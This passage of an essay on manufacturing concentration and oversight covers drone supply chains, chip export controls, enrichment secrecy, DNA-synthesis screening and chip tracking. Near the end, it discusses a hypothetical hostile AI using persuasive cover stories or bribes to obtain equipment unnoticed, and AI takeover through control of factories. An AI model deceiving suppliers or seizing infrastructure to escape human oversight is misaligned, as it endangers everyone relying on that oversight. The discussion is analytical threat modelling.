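In 2022, 97% of the drones that Ukraine imported came from China, and imports vastly outnumbered domestic drones. Ukrainian companies took over the assembly first and then began to make components. Savchii and colleagues estimated how far they had got by late 2025:

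| Component | Ukrainian share | Inputs that makers still import |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 85% | Carbon fibre, mainly from China |
| Control radios | 70% | Chips and circuit boards, many of them Chinese |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | Chips and circuit boards, many of them Chinese |
| Flight and motor controllers | 25% | Circuit boards, mostly Chinese, and chips |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | Infrared sensors and lenses, Chinese or European |
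| Motors | 12% | Magnets and bearings, almost entirely Chinese |

The shares are rough because they rest on manufacturers' own estimates of their output and of the market. But the order makes sense, because the Ukrainian share is lower for components that are harder to make. Making a frame takes a cutting machine and some carbon fibre, while a motor factory needs precision equipment and competes with Chinese firms that make far more motors.

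Even these figures overstate the industry's independence. A battery pack assembled in Ukraine counts as a Ukrainian component, but imported cells, most often Chinese, make up about 80% of its cost. The problem with measuring closure by value therefore recurs at the level of components. A drone might consist entirely of "Ukrainian" components and still be impossible to build without Chinese cells and magnets.

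Customs records can also obscure where parts were made. China directly supplied nearly 90% of the drone parts Ukraine imported in early 2024, but 28% from January to August 2026. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News warns that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech very likely came from China originally. But some of the decline is real. Vyriy, a large maker of FPV drones, bought nearly 90% of its components from China three years ago and now gets 70–80% from Ukrainian factories, according to its founder. Fulco's *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* also finds that dependence has fallen drastically since 2022, though the remaining Chinese parts are difficult to replace at the necessary scale and cost.

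Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, another large manufacturer, estimated that using only Western parts could make drones up to 60% more expensive and cut production by roughly the same percentage. If each drone cost 60% more, a fixed budget would buy about 38% fewer, or 4.4 million instead of 7 million. A 60% cut would leave only 2.8 million, so Yakovenko presumably also expects Western suppliers to run short of parts. The estimates are his alone, and he benefits from cheap components, but other executives agreed that the switch wasn't worth making on those terms.

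### Why replacing the parts is slow

Nearly all the component makers who spoke to Savchii and colleagues said they could produce more if they had the orders. Drone manufacturers with a large contract need thousands of parts at once. Local suppliers often can't afford to keep that many in stock, so the orders go to Chinese firms that can deliver immediately and charge less. Without orders, local suppliers can't expand, and their costs stay high.

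Government policy contributed to this. In 2023 Ukraine's parliament waived value-added tax and customs duties on imported drones and components. The waiver helped hundreds of small assemblers get started, but it did nothing for local firms that wanted to make components. Savchii and colleagues found that the tax and customs rules still often favour imports. Grants are useful to new companies but small next to the cost of mass production. One manufacturer had put $700,000 into a product and received a grant of $25,000.

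Component makers thought that within a year they could supply 90% of thermal cameras and half of all motors. The additional Ukrainian motors would still need Chinese magnets, and Savchii and colleagues say Ukraine can't solve this alone because the European Union and the United States have the same problem. European money doesn't remove the dependence on China either. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Ukraine had obtained an EU exemption to buy Chinese drone components.

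### Why so few companies make advanced chips

In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced processors of the day. Now only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States compete at that level. In 2025, TSMC earned about 70% of all revenue from making chips designed by other companies, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher.

The cost of a factory explains much of this. A leading factory costs $20 billion or more, and its equipment goes out of date quickly. Suppose the owner must recover $20 billion over five years from a factory that can process 360,000 silicon wafers a year. That comes to about $11,000 a wafer at full capacity and $22,000 at half capacity, before materials and staff. The most advanced wafers sell for roughly $20,000, so a newcomer with too few customers would lose money on every one.

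A newcomer would also struggle to make chips that work. An advanced chip goes through about a thousand steps. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the chips work, but at 99.9% only about 37% do. Raising the yield from 37% to 90% takes tacit knowledge that a newcomer can't buy along with the machines.

The supply of advanced chips depends on fewer companies at each step back from the customer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that chip makers use to print the finest patterns. Each machine costs around $200 million. It fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine focuses it with extremely smooth mirrors, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss. The light source comes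 from an American company that ASML bought in 2013.

Memory chips have a less extreme version of the same structure. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made roughly nine-tenths of the world's main type of computer memory in 2025. When AI companies began ordering enormous amounts, other buyers had to compete for what was left. In December 2026, Android Authority reported estimates by the market research firm IDC that AI orders and long-term supply agreements were taking about half of available memory capacity. IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and manufacturers to ship only about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. Although no government had cut them off, phone makers had nowhere else to buy memory, however many assembly plants they owned.

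### Chips from a small room

More than a decade ago, researchers at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology began developing Minimal Fab, an attempt to make chip factories much smaller. Each machine is about 30 centimetres wide and handles one half-inch wafer at a time. Sealed carriers keep dust off the wafers, so the building doesn't need a clean room. The lithography machine draws the pattern directly from a design file, which saves the cost of making masks, the stencils that ordinary factories use. A complete line costs millions of dollars instead of billions.

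These savings matter most for small orders. A laboratory that wants fifty unusual sensors would otherwise have to pay for masks and wait for a slot in a big factory. Minimal Fab suits sensors, tiny mechanical devices, some power components and simple circuits.

It can't replace TSMC. Its finest details are about half a micrometre wide, comparable to those of processors from the early to mid-1990s. Even the processor on a cheap drone's flight controller usually has details at least five times finer. Its half-inch wafers are also too small for some chips. Each wafer has an area of about 123 square millimetres, while Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, measures 814 square millimetres. The small wafers are also poorly suited to ordinary mass production, because one standard 300-millimetre wafer has as much area as 576 of them.

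Hobbyists have made simpler chips in even smaller facilities. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with about 100 transistors in his parents' garage, while an advanced processor has tens of billions. Such projects show that making simpler chips doesn't have to be centralised. But the owner of a Minimal Fab still buys specialised machines and pure silicon from other companies, so if tiny factories succeed, they might create a new concentration among the firms that equip them.

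### From chokepoint to export control

A government can use a chokepoint as a policy tool when it has authority over the supplier and the customer can't find another supplier in time. This works best if the goods are also hard to resell secretly. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running, so a banned customer can hardly buy one through a middleman. Drone motors are easier to resell secretly because they fit in a parcel and traders can relabel them in a third country.

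In October 2022 the US government began to require licences for exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Most of those chips come from Taiwan, but the rules also cover certain foreign products made with American technology or software. This lets the US restrict TSMC's exports, because TSMC can't run its factories without American tools. Under American pressure, the Netherlands had kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments also restricted exports of some older kinds of chip-making equipment.

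China's strongest chokepoint is in rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. Chinese factories make about 90% of these magnets. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks some car makers had to stop production lines. In May the US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal in which China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences. Each country controlled something the other couldn't quickly replace, which limited how far either could escalate.

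Ukraine has no comparable chokepoint to use against China. Chinese controls on drones and their parts have caused delays, raised costs and pushed Ukrainian companies towards intermediaries. China's foreign ministry describes its approach to military exports as "prudent and responsible". In *Drones*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, Tollast (2025) contrasts China's tightening controls towards Ukraine with a growing flow of components to Russia. Russia has no independent supply either. *The Drone Supply Chain War* (Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly every uncrewed system on both sides contains Chinese materials and components. China could therefore affect the balance between the two armies through its control of parts, even if it supplied neither with finished drones.

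How quickly an export control disrupts production depends on whether it covers machines or parts. A chip factory that can't buy new machines can keep using its old ones for years, but a drone factory stops when it runs out of motors. If each of Ukraine's 7 million drones a year had four motors, a six-month reserve would require 14 million motors.

### Do controls slow rivals down or make them build their own?

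American controls on chips have slowed China's chipmaking but haven't stopped it. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. SMIC used older lithography equipment and exposed the same layer several times to get finer lines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If either date is right, China will have spent about a decade without technology that its competitors could buy.

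China had been spending heavily on a domestic chip industry since 2014 and might have built its own equipment anyway, but the export controls gave its equipment makers customers. Chinese chip makers had generally preferred foreign machines that were known to work, just as Ukrainian drone makers prefer Chinese motors. Once the chip makers could no longer count on foreign suppliers, they had a reason to order from local ones, help them fix faults and pay for the next version. An export ban can therefore create the kind of demand that Ukraine's component makers lack.

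The controls were less effective at keeping AI itself from spreading. The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Yet in January 2025 it released a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time. It had trained the underlying system on about 2,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia had designed this type of chip to comply with the first version of the American rules, but the US government had since banned it too. The shortage of chips evidently made DeepSeek's work harder, but it also gave the company a reason to find methods that needed fewer of them.

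In 2010, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a Chinese fishing captain. Japan then invested in Lynas, an Australian mining company, and Japanese manufacturers learned to use less of the metals. Japan's dependence on China fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade or so. Even with plenty of money and a clear warning, Japan still bought most of its supply from China. The United States began a similar effort in July 2025, when its Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and to guarantee the company a minimum price.

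Ukraine's experience fits the same pattern over a shorter period. *Building the Arsenal* links each Chinese restriction to higher costs and later deliveries, and its editor writes of prices tripling overnight. The report gives before-and-after prices for only one finished drone, and that increase was smaller. The price of the Mavic 3 rose from about $2,600 to $2,900 when its Chinese manufacturer, DJI, stopped direct sales to Ukraine and Russia in April 2022. In October 2025, when China announced much broader restrictions on rare earths, FDD's *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine's Surging Drone Industry* (2025) warned that they might halt the Ukrainian industry. China suspended most of the new measures within weeks, after Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and Ukrainian production rose sharply the next year. This was hardly a fair test of the warning, and the effect of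 a complete and lasting cut-off is still unknown.

China is now trying to control designs and know-how as well as materials. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites and apps. It also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The exemption reflects a practical limit on control, since anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it and give copies to others, whereas a motor factory has to keep buying magnets.

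## Are a few large plants easier to watch than many small ones?

Officials can enforce an export control only if they find out who is making, buying and passing on the goods. Hanson assumed in 2008 that this is easier when production is centralised. In the comments on "Whither Manufacturing?", a reader called James, probably the James Miller who had written a guest post for the debate, argued that the opposite could be true, using shipyards as an example.

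### Three shipyards or three thousand

Hanson's argument was about inspection. If only three yards can build the most advanced ships, a government tracking new ships has only three places to watch. If 3,000 yards can build them, visiting three would cover only 0.1% of the yards.

James imagined a secret fleet that needs a third of all shipbuilding capacity. With three equal yards, the organiser has to win over the top managers of one yard. With 3,000, the managers of a thousand yards have to keep quiet. Suppose one manager in each yard knows the secret, and each keeps it with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that nobody talks is:

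P(secret kept) = 0.99^(number of managers who know)

That is 99% for one manager and about 0.004% for a thousand. James also expected some yards to be worse than others at keeping secrets, so a project spread over many yards would probably include one that leaked them.

James offered this example in reply to Hanson, who had objected that a big yard should contain more potential whistleblowers. Suppose the industry employs 300,000 people, so that a third of its capacity requires 100,000 workers, whether they work in one yard or in a thousand yards of 100 people each. If each worker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of talking, the chance that nobody talks is about 37% in either case. When the risk of a leak depends only on individual workers, the size of the yards doesn't affect the chance that James's fleet stays secret.

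James accepted that Hanson would be right if the government does the watching and the project needs only one yard, however small. Whistleblowers strengthen Hanson's argument in that case, because a smaller yard has fewer people who could talk. If each person is equally likely to talk, the secret has a 99.9% chance of staying safe in a yard of 100 people, compared with 37% in a yard of 100,000.

For a project that needs a large share of the industry, James conceded more than he had to. Inspectors don't need to visit every yard, because a random sample will probably include one that is involved:

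| Yards involved, out of 3,000 | Chance that three random visits find one | Visits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2,850 |
| 30 | 3% | About 285 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 8 |

Small plants are therefore hard to watch mainly when a project needs only a few of them. A single dangerous device might need only one plant, whereas a war fleet would need many. The results in the table also depend on inspectors arriving without warning and recognising what they see.

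Whether to count managers or workers depends on how much the workers understand. In 1937 and 1938, Japan began building the two largest battleships in history, one in the naval yard at Kure and one in a private yard at Nagasaki. Thousands of people worked on them behind screens, but few saw the full plans, and American intelligence underestimated the size of the guns throughout the war. Foreign inspectors had no right to enter either yard. James had also mentioned that a military that hides its work from outsiders may prefer a few big yards.

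### Uranium enrichment: from vast plants to small ones

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations need slightly enriched uranium, while weapons need much higher enrichment. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked on enrichment at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and most didn't know what it was for. A few scientists elsewhere in the bomb project did know, and they passed the secret to the Soviet Union.

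Early uranium enrichment plants were hard to hide because of their size. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear policy scholar R. Scott Kemp, who notes that early American enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year could fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it.

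Secrecy depends as much on the number of people involved as on the size of the building. If each person has a 1% chance of talking, fifty people would keep a secret about 61% of the time, while ten thousand almost never would. A diffusion plant was so large that inspectors could find it from its power lines. A weapons programme based on centrifuges might need only one small plant, and Hanson expected that case to be the hardest to watch.

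Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that better technology and wider access to information eventually enable developing countries to build such plants, and that they probably already can. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. MIT News reports that he also found today's policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. Kemp concludes that if countries can make weapons secretly with their own technology, institutions that focus on technology will be inadequate, and governments may have to return to ones that focus on why countries want the bomb.

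His evidence counts most strongly against export controls, because a country that can make its own equipment doesn't need a foreign supplier. It counts less against inspection, which doesn't depend on where the equipment came from. Not everyone accepts his conclusion. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, calls the article well researched but points out that American specialists have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict supply or reduce demand, and doubts that one article will settle it.

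The Non-Proliferation Treaty still sets the main rules in 2026. Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. More than 140 countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to places not declared as nuclear sites. Counting uranium remains useful when plants shrink, because even a small plant needs uranium, and inspectors can notice when some is missing from a declared stock.

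The record of finding hidden plants is mixed. An Iranian exile group exposed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. In 2009 the American, British and French governments announced that Iran was building another enrichment site inside a mountain at Fordow, which their intelligence services had been following. In 2010 North Korea, which had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, surprised visiting American scientists by showing them a finished centrifuge plant. Outsiders learned about these plants from exiles, spies or the owner, not from routine inspection, and any plants that were never found are missing from this record.

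Inspectors can also lose access to plants they already know about, as they did with Iran's main nuclear plants. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify its stock of highly enriched uranium.

### Gene synthesis: watching the supplier or the machine

Yudkowsky imagined an AI ordering proteins by mail and assumed that the supplier would not object. Researchers commonly order custom DNA the same way. A company that makes it can compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. If there are only a few suppliers, as with Hanson's three shipyards, officials have few places to watch, but this helps only if every supplier makes these checks.

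Several large companies formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders voluntarily. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says that many leading American firms already apply the standards that a new bill would impose. But voluntary screening is weakest against the people it is meant to stop. Even if companies with 80% of the market screen their orders, a dishonest customer can look for a supplier among the other 20%.

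Companies that screen orders can also miss dangerous ones. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent what they had ordered. But screening software is easy to improve. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past some screening programs, and the developers then updated the programs to catch most of them. Centralised production has an advantage here, because one update to a large supplier's software improves the screening of every order it receives.

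American rules on screening are unsettled. A 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticises the order for creating uncertainty instead of strengthening oversight.

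Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill on 29 January 2026 that would make screening compulsory (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the bill includes identity checks, audits, and a way to detect, without exposing other customers' data, orders that a customer has split between suppliers. Penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. The summary lists the bill as introduced but not passed.

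It isn't enough for each supplier to check its own orders, because a customer can split an order by buying one harmless-looking piece from each of five companies, so that none of them sees the whole. Five suppliers can compare their records, but five hundred would find it harder, and owners of private machines might have no records to compare.

Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory, could remove the need for an outside supplier. The Arms Control Association worries that their spread, together with better AI, could let someone secretly make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would therefore cover companies that make, distribute or resell the machines, as well as those that sell DNA.

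A machine maker can check a buyer's identity once, at the sale. To check what the buyer makes afterwards, the maker has to build screening into the machine and keep it up to date. The owner can tamper with the machine in private and at length, while a mail-order customer has no such access to a supplier's computers. No public record yet shows how well built-in screening works at scale.

### Printed guns: putting the duty on the printer

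Lawmakers in New York and California have chosen the same approach for 3D printers, which are far more common than DNA synthesisers. *'It's not going to work'* (Lieb, 2026) cites an industry estimate that the number of 3D printers worldwide grew from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million. Inspectors can't visit them all, and one printer is enough to make a gun.

American police are finding more home-made guns. Lieb reports that they sent federal authorities about 1,600 such guns linked to crimes in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023. But the figures don't separate printed guns from those assembled from kits or made with other tools, and police may also have become better at reporting them. Moms Demand Action, which campaigns for gun control, cites the case of an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers.

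Most state laws apply to the person who makes the gun or shares the design. Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington tightened their rules in 2026, according to News From The States. New York went further in May with a statute that forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state without technology that blocks the printing of gun parts (New York State Senate, *Three-dimensional printers*, 2026).

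The ban can't take effect until a working group of experts recommends standards. The group has a year to do so after it convenes, according to a related section published by the New York State Senate. Lieb reports that the duty on printers begins in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the group decides that the technology isn't yet feasible.

California's law, which took its final form in September 2026, depends on a standard that doesn't exist. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM International, a private standards organisation, has published one, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). The department can stop checking if there is no standard by July 2029. If ASTM does publish one, the department has up to two years to write the rules, so a standard published just before the cut-off might not affect sales until 2031.

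An earlier version of the bill was much stricter. It would have required manufacturers to vouch for each model and the state to publish a list of approved printers, and it would have made it a crime to disable the technology to make guns. The final law dropped the list and the crime. It also does not apply to existing machines, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*.

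Experts disagree about whether blocking can work. A printer could compare the shape of each design with a library of gun parts and refuse to print close matches. An employee of Physna, a company that develops such software, told Lieb that geometric search is mature and ready for this job. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' legislation, still said blocking wouldn't work, because criminals would alter their designs or print them elsewhere. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that ASTM will never issue a standard, because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless ones. Stevenson writes for the 3D-printing trade and opposes these laws, and "never" is a strong prediction, but the similarity in shapes is a real problem for blocking.

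Even good software would mostly block harmless objects, because so few prints are gun parts. Suppose one print in 100,000 is a gun part, and the software catches 95% of gun parts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else. It would block about 100 harmless objects for each gun part it stopped. Users who couldn't print a coat hook or a pipe fitting would have a good reason to turn the software off.

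Many colour photocopiers already block the copying of banknotes, which shows that machines can be built to prevent some illegal uses. But central banks can print a pattern on banknotes for copiers to detect, while designers of illegal guns won't add a mark that helps a 3D printer detect their designs.

A duty on printer makers takes advantage of the fact that a few companies sell many of the world's desktop printers. The Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* suggests that rules in two such large states might lead manufacturers to change the printers they sell everywhere. The duty wouldn't cover people who build their own printers. Hobbyists can already print many of the parts and buy the rest from general suppliers, none of which sells a complete printer. The law might stop a teenager with a new printer but do little to stop an experienced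 hobbyist. There will be no evidence either way until someone sells printers with the blocking technology.

### Medicines made beside the patient

Manufacturing in hospitals is much easier to regulate. Some treatments use a patient's own cells or lose their strength within minutes or hours, so a distant factory can't supply them. In the UK, an ordinary manufacturing licence covers named sites, which suits a medicine from one or two factories but would be cumbersome for a treatment made in small batches at 200 hospitals.

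Since 23 July 2025, the UK has had special rules for medicines made at the point of care or in movable units that manufacturers can set up where patients need them. One "control site" holds the licence and is responsible for every site that makes the product. It keeps a master file that lists those sites and sets out how they must work. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) inspects the control site and can visit the others.

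This arrangement decentralises production but keeps responsibility central. Suppose the MHRA inspects the control site and ten of the 200 hospitals. If a mistake in the control site's instructions affects every hospital, the inspectors have eleven chances to notice it. If ten hospitals each have a separate problem, ten random visits would miss all ten about 59% of the time. The regulator therefore relies heavily on the control site to check its own network.

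That is more reasonable for medicines than for weapons. Hospitals want to use an approved product, and the licence holder would lose its business if it hid a site, so both have reasons to keep production visible. They may still hide mistakes, but they can't easily hide that they are making the medicine. A secret weapons workshop has no licence to lose and no patients or invoices that could reveal it.

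The rules are too new for anyone to know whether medicines made in hospitals under them are as safe for patients as factory-made ones. A fair test would compare contamination, failed batches and patient harm between the hospitals' products and a similar product from a central plant. This will take years, because serious failures should be rare and each hospital may make only a few doses.

### AI chips: concentrated production, scattered customers

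Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. If having few producers were enough for effective oversight, the US government should have little trouble keeping these chips out of China.

In early December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress during 11 hours of questioning that some of Nvidia's chips had ended up there (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Huang said Nvidia hadn't known. He also denied having a role in critical vetting procedures (Schifrin, 2026, *'Willful blindness'*). At a hearing on 3 December, senators asked about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

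Commerce Department investigators began looking in 2024 at whether Megaspeed was routing chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports no public charges or court filings as of 1 December 2026, so the suspicion remains unproven. But the length of the inquiry suggests that knowing who made a chip helps little once it has left the factory. A producer can count the chips it sells, but finding out where they are a year later requires following them through distributors, data centres and resale.

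The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to show whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspecting sites, having companies attest to where their chips are, or having the chips respond to location signals.

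To check a chip's location, a trusted server can send it a message that only that chip can answer and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply that quickly, the chip can't be in mainland China. A slow connection makes a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal arrive faster than light. A smuggler could keep the chip offline, and officials would then know that it had stopped answering but not where it had gone.

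In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is weaker evidence than a public test would be.

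The value of inspections depends on what inspectors sample. Suppose smugglers have diverted 10,000 chips out of a million. If officials could check a random 1% of all exported chips, they would almost certainly discover that some were missing. But if all 10,000 went through a single customer and officials visited a random 1% of customers, they would miss that customer 99% of the time. Location signals are attractive because they make it easy to check every chip.

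Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 refers to "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A company could therefore prepare for a visit. Inspections are also only one of several options the Commerce Department could choose from. Rehman has no legal training and says the post is not deeply researched, but the quoted wording supports the criticism. The department could still make the visits unannounced.

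The Chip Security Act is close to a vote. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Act was one of three under consideration in November, so it is probably among them. Congress had not passed the package by 5 December. Under the March version of the Act, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so tracking might not begin until the end of 2027.

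Even without tracking, a project that needs a great many chips in one place would be hard to hide. Each chip and its supporting equipment use about 1.4 kilowatts, so a data centre with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes. That power use makes it visible in much the same way as the old enrichment plants. The roughly 2,000 chips that DeepSeek used to train the system its 2025 model was built on would need only about three megawatts. If developers keep finding ways to train powerful models on fewer chips, officials will have to look for projects small enough to fit in an ordinary office building or warehouse.

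## Who gains power from concentrated production, and who from dispersed production?

Concentrated production lets governments watch the plants and cut off dangerous customers. It also gives power to whoever runs the plants, and they may be the people others are worried about. Dispersed production protects people from a monopolist but makes it easier for a small group to arm itself. Which is safer depends on whether the main threat is an AI acting against people's wishes, a dominant country or company, or a few individuals who want to do harm.

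### An AI that needs equipment

Hanson expected that if manufacturing were less local, a hostile AI would reveal itself as it gathered equipment. But Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Whither Manufacturing?* that an AI with somewhat superhuman social skills could find "good excuses or bribes" for nearly anything it wanted to do.

If an AI has to place 100 orders with outside suppliers, and each order has an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. If the AI explains its orders well enough to cut the chance to 0.01% each, the overall chance falls to about 1%. Manufacturing less locally increases the number of orders, as Hanson wanted, but Yudkowsky expected the AI to be so persuasive that the number would hardly matter.

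Hanson and Yudkowsky differed on how capable the AI would already be when it placed its first order. In his post "Wrapping Up" of 7 December 2008, Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as one where an AI goes from weak and unnoticed to unbeatable within a few weeks, with no stage in between when people could see the danger and still destroy it. A need for outside suppliers would make such a stage longer and more visible, but if there is no such stage, the AI can already outwit its suppliers by the time it deals with them.

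Hanson concluded that less local manufacturing, stronger surveillance of technology and the possibility that intelligence is multidimensional reduced his concern only "on the margin". The last of these matters for cover stories, because an AI that is brilliant at engineering might still be bad at lying to a sales manager. Hanson also doubted that an AI could grow so fast, but he called locality the "real sticking point", meaning whether one AI project could get far ahead of all the others. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content that many developers share, the whole industry might grow quickly without any one project pulling ahead. To do so, a project would need a long series of powerful insights into AI design. Even twenty insights, each doubling its power, would multiply that power only about a million times, which he thought nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky replied on the question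 of speed the next day, saying that a week only sounds short to humans. A 2 GHz processor can do about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in that time.

Yudkowsky also thought Hanson was defending the easier claim. Even if no AI pulls far ahead of the other AIs, all of them together might pull ahead of humans and agree to exclude them. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and wouldn't want to threaten those institutions by exterminating people. Dispersed production offers less protection if copies of the same AI model run all the factories, because the factories are then not very independent even if they have different owners.

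Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives Hanson some support. In its note on the industrial explosion, it argues that many routes to an AI takeover go through AI control of new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could bring a takeover sooner. But the AI might not have to hide anything. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before robots replace them. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that the AI could advise each of them, and it would also reorganise whole factories. More productive workers might double output, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again, for a total gain of roughly tenfold.

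Companies would have good reason to accept that offer. An AI that already places a factory's orders at the owner's request does not need a cover story. The 2008 exchange was about an AI that starts with no equipment and has to buy some. If people instead let an AI run existing plants, concentrated production could make a takeover easier, because the AI would need to control fewer plants.

### How a growth lead compounds

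A country could also become dominant without deceiving anyone, simply by growing faster than the rest. In an example from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries start at equal size, and each can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if it reinvests everything. One does, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. After two years, the ratio of their outputs is:

e^(0.8 × 2) ÷ e^(0.4 × 2) = e^0.8 ≈ 2.2

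The first country therefore produces about twice as much. After five years it would produce over seven times as much, and after ten years about 55 times as much. After only two years, it could match its rival's consumption with less than a quarter of its own output.

These countries diverge because one saves more. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks what would happen if countries behaved alike but larger economies grew faster. That could happen once AI and robots do all the work, because more output would pay for more workers and more research, which would raise output further. The essay uses this formula for each country:

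Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is starting output, t is time in years and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate is always k times current output. Suppose a leader has 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year at first, while everyone else together has 40% and grows at 4%:

| Years later | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
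| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If everyone's output grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader's share would stay at 60%. The formula can't hold for long, since it gives the leader infinite output after 16 years and eight months. But the leader needs only a few years of growth under the formula to far outproduce everyone else.

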